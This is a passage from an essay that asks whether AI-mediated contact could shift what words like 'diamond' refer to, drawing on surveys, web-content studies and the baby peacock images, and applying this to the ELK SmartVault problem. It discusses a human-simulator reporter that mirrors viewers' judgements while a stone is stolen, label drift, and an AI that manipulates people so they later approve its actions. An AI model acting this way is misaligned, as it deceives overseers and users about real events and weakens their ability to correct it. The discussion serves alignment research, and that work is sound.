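If both direct contact and expertise disappeared, people might still intend "diamond" to name a kind of stone defined by its nature, even without knowing what that nature was. Thorpe and Wright imagine an 18th-century chemist who knows that water contains hydrogen and oxygen but not in what proportions. If externalism is right, he is thinking about H₂O when he thinks that water flows in the Thames, even though he couldn't give the formula. Similarly, someone who has seen only generated pictures can use "diamond" for the kind of stone she thinks they show.

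This intention would have failed if people kept calling something a diamond after learning that it only looked like one, with no sense that they should correct themselves or were stretching the word. A flood of pictures might encourage this, but people can take the pictures as evidence of real stones only while they still care whether something is a diamond or just looks like one.

Some words refer to things with no hidden nature, so convention determines what the words cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of Twin Earth where people count broad, overstuffed armchairs as "sofas". No laboratory test could show that they were wrong. If shopping assistants and image generators called such armchairs "sofas" for long enough, and people followed them, the English word would come to cover those armchairs too, though it would still refer to things that people can sit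 on. AI output would have caused a reference shift, perhaps within a few years and without replacing anyone's contact with furniture.

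## How much of people's contact with the world now runs through AI

No one who uses AI systems today is in the position of Oscar on Twin Earth or the woman in the vat, who lost all contact with the things they used to talk about. How far people have moved in that direction can be partly measured. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 studied how many people use chatbots, how much online text AI has written and how often people mistake AI images for photographs. None of them set out to measure reference, so their figures show at most whether the conditions for a shift are developing.

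### Using AI and depending on it

About half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them every day, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. About four in ten use chatbots to look for information. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, and another one in ten aren't sure whether they have. Their uncertainty suggests that surveys undercount people's contact with the world through AI, since people can't report AI use they didn't notice.

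Far fewer people use chatbots to follow the news, with Gottfried and colleagues finding that 13% of American adults do. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that six months earlier, 2% of Americans said they often got news from chatbots, 7% said they sometimes did and 75% said they never did. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them does not reliably measure growth. The *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, which covers six countries with about 2,000 respondents in each, is a better source on growth. It found that between 2024 and 2025, weekly use of AI for any purpose rose from 18% to 34%, and weekly use for news rose from 3% to 6%.

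The largest survey, which YouGov runs each year for the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, has almost 100,000 respondents in 48 markets. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people now use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call AI their main source of news. Someone uses AI to learn about a subject if AI is one of her sources, and depends on it if she has no other source or would not turn to one. The thought experiments about lost contact concern people who depend completely on one source. The 1% figure is the closest estimate of their number in these surveys, but it is too high, because a person who gets most of her news from a chatbot can still hear about a flood from her neighbours.

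Chatbots also seem to be adding to people's other sources more than replacing them. The most intensive news consumers are much more likely to use chatbots (18%) than people who look at the news once a day (7%). Across 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original stories. If both figures are right, a little under half of chatbot users regularly look at the source. The Reuters Institute warns that people may exaggerate how often they do this.

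Most requests people make to chatbots about the news should produce relayed outputs. In the same survey, 42% of those who used chatbots for news asked follow-up questions about it, and about a third asked for summaries. But the survey did not check the chatbots' answers, so we don't know how many included details that no article had reported. A third of these users also asked chatbots whether a news source was reliable. If people come to check their other sources through AI too, those sources will no longer be fully independent of it.

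### How much of the web is AI-made

People who never open a chatbot still read text that AI has written. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies a large part of the web about once a month. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, took 490,000 English-language pages from the same archive for Pew. The marketing agency Graphite looked only at articles, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports its results. They arrived at very different shares:

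| Source | What it counted | Share AI wrote or edited |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in any language, August 2026 | about 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages published since ChatGPT's release | over a third |
| Axios, on Graphite | New articles, since early 2025 | about half |

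Much of the variation comes from the age of the pages. The web still holds a lot of text written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so AI's share is much higher in new text than in all text. The estimate of over a third is less certain than it looks, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology.

Both groups used the same detection software, Open Pangram, but they calculated their figures differently. Bestvater and colleagues' 10% is the share of pages the software flagged. For their 24%, Visokay and colleagues left out pages with very little text, added a second detector for English pages, and corrected for both detectors' errors. The age of the pages does not explain the gap, since both figures cover old and new pages. Language does not explain it either, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English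 pages than on others. The error correction is a good reason to prefer the higher figure, although it depends on how well the texts used to estimate those errors resemble the web as a whole.

AI text is also spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the least connected, which consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on only about 1% of pages on American university and government sites. So the sites people would use to check what a word refers to seem to have changed least. A page may also have no readers, and AI articles do much worse than human ones in search results, according to an analysis by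 Graphite described in The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026).

The detectors respond to patterns of wording, which can't show whether a text depends on the facts it reports. If a roofer gives a chatbot the right details about the roofs he repairs and checks the page it writes, the page relays facts about his business. An invented review of his work could have the same style, and both would count as AI text. None of these studies reports the second figure we would need, the share of AI text that relays no facts.

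There seems to be no comparable estimate for images, only indirect evidence that AI-made ones are becoming more common. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) uses Community Notes, which users of the social network X write to add context to misleading posts. It identifies 1,524 AI-generated images from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025. The increase could be partly due to people writing more notes or paying more attention to AI. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) examines 10,722 social media posts and finds that platforms had put AI labels on a growing share of them, but better detection might account for some of the rise.

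### Whether people can tell

A generated picture is more likely to change what someone believes about its subject if they mistake it for a photograph. How often people make this mistake depends heavily on the pictures. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested 1,664 people on 20 portraits each, some of them photographs and the rest from two image generators available in July 2025. On average, people classified 85% correctly. Accuracy fell with age, and on phones it was about 24 percentage points lower for a 65-year-old than for a 25-year-old.

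Other experiments had worse results. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, collected about 287,000 judgements from over 12,500 people who played an online quiz, of which 62% were right. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult images, and his 165 participants were right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. All these people knew that some of the pictures were fake and were trying to spot them, so people who see such pictures while scrolling through their phones probably do worse.

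*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which appears to reanalyse Kim and Kim's data, reports that people correctly identified 85.7% of the real photographs and 84.7% of the AI portraits. So they dismissed real photographs as AI-generated about as often as they accepted AI portraits as real. Someone who wrongly dismisses a photograph of a real thing loses some of the contact that might have corrected her beliefs about it.

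How recognition rates affect a person's beliefs depends on what share of the pictures she sees is AI-made, which nobody has measured. If she judged both real and generated pictures with 62% accuracy, and one picture in ten were generated, about 6% of the pictures she accepted as real would be generated. If half were generated, the figure would be 38%. Raising her accuracy to 85% would reduce these figures to about 2% and 15%. For most subjects, the share of generated pictures is probably still low enough that even a poor judge is mostly right about the pictures she accepts as real. But for a subject that people rarely photograph and often generate, more than half of the pictures might be generated.

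### The baby peacock

One such subject was the baby peacock. A real chick is small and brownish, and looks rather like a young pheasant. On 23 April 2023, someone on X posted a picture of a supposed baby peacock with bright blue feathers, and it spread to Facebook, TikTok, Weibo and elsewhere. The fact-checking site Snopes found the picture in Adobe's stock image library, where it was labelled as AI-generated, but the label was missing from the copies that spread.

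The same thing happened in 2024 with image searches for baby peacocks. According to PetaPixel's *AI is Muddying Google Image Search Results and People Aren’t Happy* (2024), someone made a video of a baby peacock and clearly marked it as AI, but another user then posted it as real. By 7 October, people were sharing a screenshot of a Google image search for "baby peacock" in which only four of the fifteen results showed real birds. Creative Bloq's *Google’s “AI slop” invasion feels like the beginning of the end* also reported the screenshot. When PetaPixel tried the search, Google returned "several" AI images, some of which were now illustrations in Snopes articles explaining that they were fake. IFLScience's *AI-generated images in search* describes the same problem on Bing. AI images were certainly prominent in searches for baby peacocks in late 2024, but the count of four comes from one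 user's search, and results can differ between people and from day to day.

Nobody seems to have published a later count. Google said in 2024 that it would label AI images, but only those that carried a particular kind of information about their origin, which a picture can easily lose when it is copied. In July 2026 the company also announced image generation inside the AI summaries at the top of its search results, according to PPC Land's *Google brings image generation into AI Overviews as Google Images turns 25*. The next month, some users who searched for recipes saw AI-generated pictures of the food. Google called this a small experiment and stopped it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With AI-Generated Images In The Wild (Test Paused)* (2026).

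The picture of the blue chick is a generated output, because it didn't depend on any particular bird looking like that. It may not even depend much on what chicks in general look like. The colour probably came from pictures of adult males, in which case the image would have looked much the same if all real chicks had been grey.

We can apply the reaction test to someone who has seen only pictures of blue chicks by showing her a real chick and telling her where the pictures came from. If she says, "So I was wrong about what baby peacocks look like," then she had been using "baby peacocks" to refer to the young of a real bird all along. The pictures had only misled her about what the chicks look like, as Christmas cards might mislead someone about robins.

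She might instead say, "That's not what I meant." This would be only weak evidence of a shift, because she might have been searching for the picture her friend sent her. In that case the brown chick isn't what she was looking for, just as a person who asks for "the Eiffel Tower" in a souvenir shop does not want the one in Paris. To show that the phrase itself had changed, she would have to deny that the brown chick was a baby peacock at all, even though she knew it had hatched from a peahen's egg, and other speakers would have to agree with her. If she accepted both uses and asked which one people had in mind, the phrase would have gained a second sense.

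No one has run this test, but people's reactions to the episode point strongly to the first answer. Snopes said the picture "wasn't real". People who shared the screenshot complained that the search engine had failed to find baby peacocks, which makes sense only if "baby peacocks" refers to birds. These people already knew the picture was fake. Those who left delighted comments under the blue chick might have reacted differently, but they seem to have been delighted because they thought a bird really looked like that.

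The reference of "baby peacock" would also be unusually hard to shift. Anyone who knows what "baby" and "peacock" refer to can work out what the phrase refers to, so it would have to come to mean something other than its two words combined. A single word for a little-known animal would be easier to shift, because people couldn't work out its reference this way.

### A bird made from a photograph

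Some images combine a photograph with detail that software adds. *AI-generated images and their impact on birding*, on the website of the British bird charity RSPB, explains that Adobe Photoshop can generate an image from a written instruction and use a reference photograph to make the colours and textures more realistic. The writer tried this with a photograph of a common sandpiper, a small brown and white wading bird.

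If that sandpiper had been darker, the generated bird would probably have been darker too, so the image relays something about a real bird. But the image did not depend on whether any bird was standing in the scene it showed, so it is a generated output with respect to the bird's presence. A birdwatcher could learn roughly what the real bird's plumage looked like from the image, but would be mistaken to accept it as proof of a sighting.

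The accurate plumage might make matters worse for her, because it encourages trust in the rest of the picture, whereas odd feathers can reveal that a picture is wholly invented. If an image gave a sandpiper's feathers to a bird of some unknown shape, and a birdwatcher took it for a new species and named it, her name would refer to nothing, like "Vulcan", Le Verrier's name for a planet that doesn't exist. It would not refer to sandpipers just because their feathers were in the picture.

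### New words for the same things

There is better evidence that AI changes which words people choose. The best known example is "delve", which early versions of ChatGPT greatly overused. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied its use in podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which they have since extended to episodes from as late as April 2026. They analysed 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation. They estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than this estimate. It later fell to 15% below the estimate, perhaps because people had learned to associate the word with AI.

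The evidence from other sources is similar but less direct. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) finds a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted spoken English, but acknowledges that AI may only have amplified changes already under way. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) finds that words an AI model overuses have become more common in news writing, while comparison words have not. It is hard to tell whether journalists have changed their vocabulary or used AI to write. An audit that Visokay and colleagues cite detected AI use in about 9% of articles from American newspapers in the summer of 2025.

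Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment that rules out such explanations. They had 496 people play a game in which a chatbot described a picture and the player had to find it among others. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" or "cup". The players then did unrelated puzzles for three minutes and described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

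This shows that a few minutes with a chatbot can affect people's words without their knowing it. But the game worked only because "mug" and "cup" both led players to the same picture. A person who switches from one word to the other still refers to the same object, and a podcast host who now says "delve" instead of "explore" still refers to the same activity. In a reference shift, the word would stay the same while the object changed, so counting words could not detect it. If 16th-century Venetians had kept writing "Madagascar" as often as before, the frequency of the name would not have shown that it was coming to refer to an island.

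### A study that could detect a shift

The picture game could be adapted to look for changes in reference. Researchers would need something that people can handle but don't already have a word for, such as an obscure fruit that is dull green and has a thick skin. They could give it an invented name, "tavo", and prepare generated pictures that make it look bright orange. The study might then go like this:

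1. The researchers introduce the name for the real fruit and divide participants at random into groups. One group handles only fruit, another sees only generated pictures, and the rest get a mixture, with pictures making up 25%, 50% or 75% of their encounters.
2. For several weeks, participants use the word with one another to find, describe and trade tavos. New members gradually replace the old ones and learn the word only from them.
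3. Participants choose the most typical tavo from a set of pictures. This measures their mental image of it.
4. They then see a closed box and a screen showing an orange tavo, learn that the box contains the dull green fruit, and say whether "There is a tavo in the box" is true.
5. Finally, the researchers explain how they made the pictures and ask participants whether they want to change any earlier answers. A few weeks later, they observe how participants use the word when nobody is asking about it.

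A participant who picks the orange picture in the third step but accepts the green fruit in the fourth has an inaccurate picture of tavos, but her word still refers to the same thing. If she first rejects the green fruit but changes her answer on learning the facts, she was mistaken about tavos, as most people seem to have been about peacock chicks. The referent would have shifted only if informed participants kept rejecting the fruit, kept using "tavo" for the thing in the pictures, and understood one another when they did. The delay before the last observation guards against answers participants make up on the spot.

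The mixed groups would help decide between rival theories. If the word's reference changes once pictures make up more than a certain share of encounters, this would support Devitt's approach and suggest how much a picture counts compared with a real fruit. If even people who have seen only pictures accept the green fruit once they know the facts, their intention to use the word as the first speakers did probably matters more than the number of pictures or fruits they have seen. Researchers could also add to some groups one person who can recognise the real fruit, to test how much deference to experts matters.

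Researchers would have to follow the same speakers for years to learn what is happening to old words, because an experiment with a new word can't show this. They would need to record how people encounter the things those words name, how much of that contact is AI-mediated, and whether the outputs are relayed or generated. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* says that even proving AI's influence on vocabulary would take a study of this kind, and calls it extremely difficult. The study should include children, who may learn some words from generated pictures before they meet the real thing, and words with no hidden nature, such as "sofa", which could change sooner than "diamond".

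The panel would also have to be large. If 1% of speakers had begun to use "diamond" for appearances, a sample of 500 would contain about five of them, and careless answers could easily produce as many false cases. Asking the same questions about a word like "spoon", which almost everyone learns at the table, would show roughly how many strange answers to expect without a shift.

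## What a shift would do to a truthful AI reporter

No survey or experiment has yet found anyone who uses "diamond" to mean what a screen shows, but we can still work out how such a shift would affect the SmartVault, where people watch a diamond on a camera feed and ask an AI reporter about it.

### Two readings of one sentence

In present-day English, "The diamond is in the room" is true if the stone is there. If "diamond" had shifted completely to refer to AI-presented appearances, the sentence would be true whenever the feed showed a diamond in the room, whatever was on the pedestal. We can call these the stone reading and the feed reading. The feed reading is the best case for the human simulator, but it isn't the most likely outcome, because an appearance is a poorer candidate for a referent than an island.

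| Stone | Feed | Stone reading | Feed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the room | Shows a diamond | True | True |
| In the room | Shows an empty pedestal | True | False |
| Gone | Shows a diamond | False | True |
| Gone | Shows an empty pedestal | False | False |

The readings lead to different answers when the feed misrepresents whether the stone is there. A broken camera might show an empty pedestal while the stone is safe, alarming the owner needlessly. Christiano and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which the stone is missing but the feed still shows it in place.

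Suppose that the vault runs 1,000 times. In 900 runs the stone stays and the feed shows it. In 90 a thief takes it and the feed shows an empty pedestal. In the other 10 the stone is gone but the feed still shows a diamond, because the thief has left a fake or tampered with the camera. If the predictor is always right about the stone, and a person watching would always go by the feed, the two reporters score as follows:

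| Reporter | Correct on the stone reading | Correct on the feed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator aimed at the stone | 100% | 99% |
| Human simulator | 99% | 100% |

The difference of one percentage point is more serious than it looks, because the stone disappears in 100 runs and the human simulator misses 10 of those thefts. After a shift, the same 10 answers would count as correct, so a reporter can become truthful without any change in what the reporter, the vault or the thief did.

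The table's reporter is "aimed at the stone" because developers trained it before the shift and then left it alone. A direct translator answers in human concepts, so if the concept of a diamond changed, the reporter would have to change too to remain a direct translator.

The human simulator still copies people's judgements on the feed reading, and it scores 100% only because people rarely misread the feed. If the picture showed a diamond in a dark corner where viewers overlooked it, the human simulator would answer "no" and be wrong on that reading too.

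### A question about something people can already see

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give exact definitions of truthfulness and honesty. They describe the world as a set of variables with unique names, and treat a question as the name of one variable. Let *Y* be whether the stone is in the room, and *D* the reporter's answer. The answer is truthful if *D* = *Y*. It is honest if *D* is the value of *Y* that the AI system considers most probable, given what it has observed:

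Pr(*Y* = *D* | observations) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y* | observations), for every possible value *y*

Let *F* be whether the feed shows a diamond. A shift would make "the diamond is in the room" refer to *F* instead of *Y*, so an answer would be truthful if *D* = *F*. Friedl and colleagues do not consider this shift. They assume that the developers and the AI system share a language in which every question refers unambiguously to one variable, and they leave problems of reference to future work.

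After a shift, their definition of honesty can count a sincere answer as dishonest. Suppose a reporter that still uses the old meaning believes that the stone is gone and the feed is intact, and answers "no". Its answer would count as dishonest because it considers *F* = yes most probable. But an American in London who says she has no chicory in her bag, when she has what the British call chicory, isn't lying, because she is using the word in a different sense from her listener. It seems better to call the reporter honest but out of date. Its listener, who can see a diamond on the screen, would probably conclude that it was faulty and ask someone to fix it.

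Friedl and colleagues also distinguish observable variables from latent ones, which the questioner cannot observe directly. Their example is Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. For someone outside the vault, the stone is latent and the feed is observable, so a shift would turn a question about something hidden into one about something they can see. Galle's telescope let people see Neptune itself, but a shift would give people no new knowledge of the pedestal and would take away their usual way of asking about it.

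The difficulty of training an honest reporter would also appear to go away. Friedl and colleagues prove that, even with perfect labels, a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable system over another may produce a system that predicts the evaluators' verdicts, as long as those evaluators would make mistakes in some situation outside training. But people who can see the feed need never be wrong about what it shows. After a complete shift, predicting their verdict and answering truthfully could give the same answers, and the theorem would no longer apply to this question. Developers could have a truthful reporter that told viewers only what they could see for themselves.

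### What the labels would teach

Developers train the reporter on labels, the answers that people give about particular runs. If what people's words refer to shifted, their labels would change too, which we can call label drift. This would be hard to spot because the stone and the feed agree in 990 of the 1,000 runs, and people would label those runs the same way before and after a shift. Only the other 10 could reveal a difference, and only if the labeller knew that the stone was gone.

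Christiano and colleagues consider one strategy that would provide such labels. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the run herself. She knows that she put a fake on the pedestal, so she answers "no" where a watcher would answer "yes", and her label counts against the human simulator. They conclude that this isn't enough, because a reporter could learn to reason as an exceptionally thorough person would and still miss tampering that no person could understand. A shift would create a different problem. The operator would know about the fake and still answer "yes" because the feed showed a diamond, so labels meant to favour the direct translator would reward a reporter for following the screen.

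Labels from the middle of a shift would be worse in some ways. Suppose informed people label all 10 runs, 6 on the stone reading and 4 on the feed reading. A reporter that always follows the stone matches 996 of the 1,000 labels, and one that always follows the feed matches 994. A third reporter could match all 1,000 by working out which labels came from which kind of speaker. If it relied on how the questioner used the word, it might answer each person in the sense they meant. If it relied on an accidental clue, such as the model of camera, it would switch between senses for no good reason, and users wouldn't know which sense they were getting.

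Without any such clue, a reporter trained to give probabilities might learn to say that there was a 40% chance of a diamond. That would be a bad answer whether "diamond" meant a stone that was certainly gone or a picture that was certainly there. Mixed labels would also fall outside the problem that Christiano and colleagues set themselves. One of their informal criteria for showing that a system knows better than it answers is that the question is unambiguously about something "out there" in the world in all the relevant training examples.

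Label drift differs from ordinary labelling error, in which the right answer stays the same and better information can bring the labels closer to it. A person who mistakes a fake for a diamond and answers "yes" is wrong about the stone, and would change her answer if she learned the truth. Such mistakes can still do great damage. Friedl and colleagues prove that if evaluators make mistakes in a pattern that a system can learn, every system that performs optimally under that training will copy the evaluators instead of answering honestly.

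The remedies that Christiano and colleagues suggest for labelling errors all depend on this. They would train an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken, and penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is better. They would also look for the few labels with a surprisingly large influence on the reporter, and recheck or discard them. After a shift, the critic could tell a labeller that the pedestal held only glass, and she could reply that she knew that and the diamond was still there. The search for surprising labels could even do harm, because if only a few labellers still used "diamond" for stones, developers might discard their labels.

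The newer method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) has the same limit. It trains a language model with evaluators of varying quality and tells the model how good each one is, in the hope that the model will later answer as an ideal evaluator would want. This could help with evaluators who are careless or easily fooled. But "better" here means better informed, and after a shift even a perfectly informed evaluator would say "The diamond is there" about a picture.

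### Whether a belief means what it tracks

So far we have assumed that "diamond" has shifted. One theory of meaning implies that the meanings of words would shift quite easily to follow a reliable AI feed. In *ELK Thought Dump*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski suggests that a belief means an event to the extent that the belief tracks whether the event happens. He adapts this from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Nozick held that a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true.

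"Would" can be read here counterfactually, as what she would believe if someone intervened to change the facts, or correlationally, as how likely she is to have the belief when the event is real and when it isn't. Demski prefers the correlational reading for judging what a predictor knows. If a predictor sees someone push the first domino in a row, it knows that the last will fall. But it would still expect the last domino to fall if someone secretly held it up, so the counterfactual reading wrongly implies that it never knew.

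Suppose a viewer learns about the vault only from its feed. In the 1,000 runs, she believes the diamond is there in all 910 where the feed shows one and in none of the 90 where it doesn't. She also believes it in all 900 runs where the diamond is present, but in 10 of the 100 where it is gone. Her belief tracks the feed perfectly and the diamond imperfectly, so on the correlational version it means the feed more than the diamond. The counterfactual version gives the same result, because she would still believe the diamond was there if someone swapped it for a good fake, but not if someone blanked the screen.

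A better camera would narrow the gap but not reverse it. If everything she learns about the stone comes through the feed, her belief can be at most as strongly correlated with the stone as with the feed.

This result applies even to a night watchman watching an ordinary security monitor today, without new habits or a generation that grew up with screens, and it seems wrong about him. When he says that the diamond is there, he is talking about the stone, and if there is a fake on the pedestal, he is mistaken. Tracking leaves little room for regular mistakes, because a belief that is regularly wrong about one thing is often regularly right about something else. Demski acknowledges that his proposal doesn't match how people usually talk about meaning, since it associates each statement with a cloud of probabilities rather than anything specific. It is more convincing as an account of what a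 listener can learn. If Alice knows what Bob's statements correlate with, she knows what to conclude when he speaks, whatever his words refer to.

Tracking gives more sensible results for a word that many people use, because they don't all rely on the same feed. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* makes a similar point about sensors. With only a camera, we can't define "the diamond is safe" as the normal cause of a reassuring picture, because other events on the causal path to that picture fit the definition equally well. With a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, we can trace both signals back to their nearest common cause, which is normally the diamond. If a robber has tampered with both sensors, the nearest common cause is the robber.

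Speakers detect diamonds in different ways, and the stones are what those ways have in common, as on Dretske's account. But if one AI system produced the picture, the weight reading and the jeweller's report, the beliefs people formed from them would all trace back to that system. People's beliefs about diamonds would then track its output better than they tracked the stones.

Christiano and colleagues come close to a tracking view in one of their borderline cases. They imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI system that knows about viruses. In their view, if ten people catch flu at a party, the reporter should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people use the word to explain. If a poisoner produced the same pattern by working through the guest list, the reporter should say no. By that standard, "diamond" would go on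 naming stones as long as stones normally caused people's sightings of diamonds. It's less clear what the standard would imply if an AI system normally caused those sightings. Christiano and colleagues treat the case as philosophically fuzzy and would not build an argument on it.

### When the AI system causes the shift itself

Suppose the company that runs the vault also supplies most of the pictures and explanations from which people learn the word "diamond". Its reporter, a human simulator, says the diamond is there when the pedestal holds a fake. People learn the word partly from answers like this one. Some of them later label runs for the company, and their labels reward the next reporter for giving the same answer. After enough rounds, the answer, false at first, might become true, partly because the company's reporters kept giving it. Nobody would have to plan this, just as nobody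 planned for "Madagascar" to become the name of an island.

A capable AI system might also cause such a change as part of a plan. If it searches for actions that people will later approve of, changing the people can work as well as protecting the stone. Christiano and colleagues call this danger subtle manipulation. In one of their examples, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist makes a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. He can review his reasoning and find nothing wrong with it.

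They would not expect their reporter to warn the viewer. They aim only for what they call narrow elicitation, which means getting answers to questions that already make sense to the person asking, when the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. The reporter should reveal that a camera is filming a moving picture of a person, or that someone has replaced a chair with an identical one. It doesn't have to explain unfamiliar concepts or settle borderline cases. If an AI system built a strawberry out of atoms, the reporter needn't decide whether it was really a strawberry, but it should not say that someone had picked it from a plant. The effects of the advertisement are outside these limits, because the viewer can't tell a clever plan he doesn't understand from chance.

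In the paperclip case, the viewer comes to want more paperclips, but he still means the same thing by "paperclip". Christiano and colleagues don't discuss manipulation that changes what a word refers to, but their argument seems to imply that narrow elicitation would miss this too. They ask about the history of the chair and the strawberry without checking whether the words still refer to the same things. After a shift, someone who asked whether "the same diamond" had been in the room all day could get a truthful "yes" about an image that had stayed on the screen.

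They mention changed meanings once, in a footnote on a different subject. One of their strategies searches for the change to a person's model of the world that would most improve her predictions, and then has her answer questions using the new model. They worry that the best model might not include familiar concepts such as "diamond". In the footnote, they add that keeping the concepts but changing their meaning would be "just as bad", or worse if the person didn't notice.

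The proposal for dealing with manipulation relies on manipulation being rare. Before the viewer sees the advertisement, he could go on to watch any of a thousand others, and in almost all of those futures he doesn't care about paperclips. The future in which he cares about them is unusual, so the AI system can avoid it without anyone understanding how the advertisement works. This might also catch a deliberate plan to change what "diamond" refers to, since the word would still refer to stones in most other futures. It would not catch a shift that resulted from ordinary use of AI, because the same shift would happen in most futures.

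Christiano and colleagues recognise that this weakness can arise without a manipulator. They imagine that most small changes to the atmosphere would slowly make people irrational. People would then stay sane in only a minority of the possible futures, so a rule of trusting the majority would favour the irrational ones. They suggest keeping people, where possible, in conditions like those they are adapted to.

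More recent research on how AI changes people's minds is also mostly about judgement. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes an idealised user who has no emotions or vague goals and updates on every new piece of information, but may still gradually come to believe something that doesn't fit reality. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) gives the example of someone who starts by exploring arguments with an AI system and ends up repeating its political claims in public without checking them. Comparing people's beliefs with the facts can reveal both kinds of change. But if a word's referent had shifted along with the belief, the belief might have become true, and the comparison would show no error.

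Research on language comes closer to the question but doesn't answer it. The vocabulary studies count words without examining their meaning, as *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* notes. *Technohybridism* (2026) discusses meaning, but argues that AI changes how people come to express and share ideas, and denies that machine output is replacing human meaning.

A shift could matter well beyond the vault, because Christiano and colleagues hope to use narrow answers to let people leave the hardest questions to their future selves. A person would use the reporter to compare possible versions of herself tomorrow, for instance by asking which had eaten and was safe, and would choose one to make the next decision. That version would choose the next, and so on through many steps. The researchers accept that small mistakes could build up. But if words can shift, the process could also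 go wrong without anyone making a mistake. Each version might correctly report, in her own words, that she was safe, while the last used "safe" for something the first would not have called safe.

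## Choosing which meaning the reporter should answer in

If "safe" or "diamond" can come to refer to something new, the developers of a reporter have to decide which meaning it should answer in. Suppose that in 2080 a woman asks the SmartVault's reporter, "Is the diamond there?" By then "diamond" refers only to AI-presented appearances. She has inherited the vault, and the stone in it would still fetch a fortune from a few collectors abroad, though she has never thought about that. Last night a thief replaced the stone with a glass copy, so the screen looks the same as ever. The reporter could follow any of four policies:

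1. Under a present-language policy, it answers in the language the asker speaks when she asks.
2. Under a fixed-date policy, it answers in the language of a date that the developers chose, such as 2026.
3. Under an informed-answer policy, it gives the answer she would accept after learning all the facts.
4. Under a separate-report policy, it describes the thing and its appearance separately and lets her decide which she was asking about.

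Nobody seems to have proposed any of these policies for words that have shifted. The present-language and fixed-date policies were constructed for comparison, although Kripke's appeal to habit, which Noonan discusses, gives the present-language policy some support.

The other two policies extend earlier work. The informed-answer policy combines Evans's reaction test with narrow elicitation, in which Christiano and colleagues also appeal to someone who understands what is happening. The separate-report policy builds on Christiano and colleagues' requirement that a reporter distinguish the ordinary history behind a reassuring picture from other histories that would produce the same picture. For instance, happy people on camera might be automata built to look human, or actors trained to look happy.

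### Madagascar and the missing diamond

A good policy should work both for the heir's question and for someone today who asks, "Is Madagascar an island?" In the philosophers' simplified history, the name referred to part of the mainland in the 13th century. The policies give these answers:

| Policy | "Is Madagascar an island?" (today) | "Is the diamond there?" (2080) |
|---|---|---|
| Present language | Yes | Yes |
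| Fixed date, 13th century | No | No |
| Fixed date, 2026 | Yes | No |
| Informed answer, if she need only accept it as true | Yes | Yes |
| Informed answer, if she must also accept it as adequate | Yes | No, or a fuller answer |
| Separate report | The island is; the coast that first had the name is not | The stone is gone; the screen still shows a diamond |

A reporter that used 13th-century meanings would misplace Madagascar for a modern asker, and might send her to the Somali coast if she wanted directions. The present-language reporter gets Madagascar right but tells the heir that the diamond is there. That answer isn't false, because in her language the sentence is about what the screen shows, but she has lost a fortune and the answer gives her no reason to suspect it.

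The informed-answer policy depends on what "accept" means. After a complete shift, the heir could learn about the theft and still say that "The diamond is there" is true, since that response is how we identify a complete shift with the reaction test. If the reporter only has to give an answer she would accept as true, it will say "yes", as it would under the present-language policy. But she would surely complain that "yes" left out the theft. The two policies differ in this case only if the informed answer must also tell her what she would have wanted to know.

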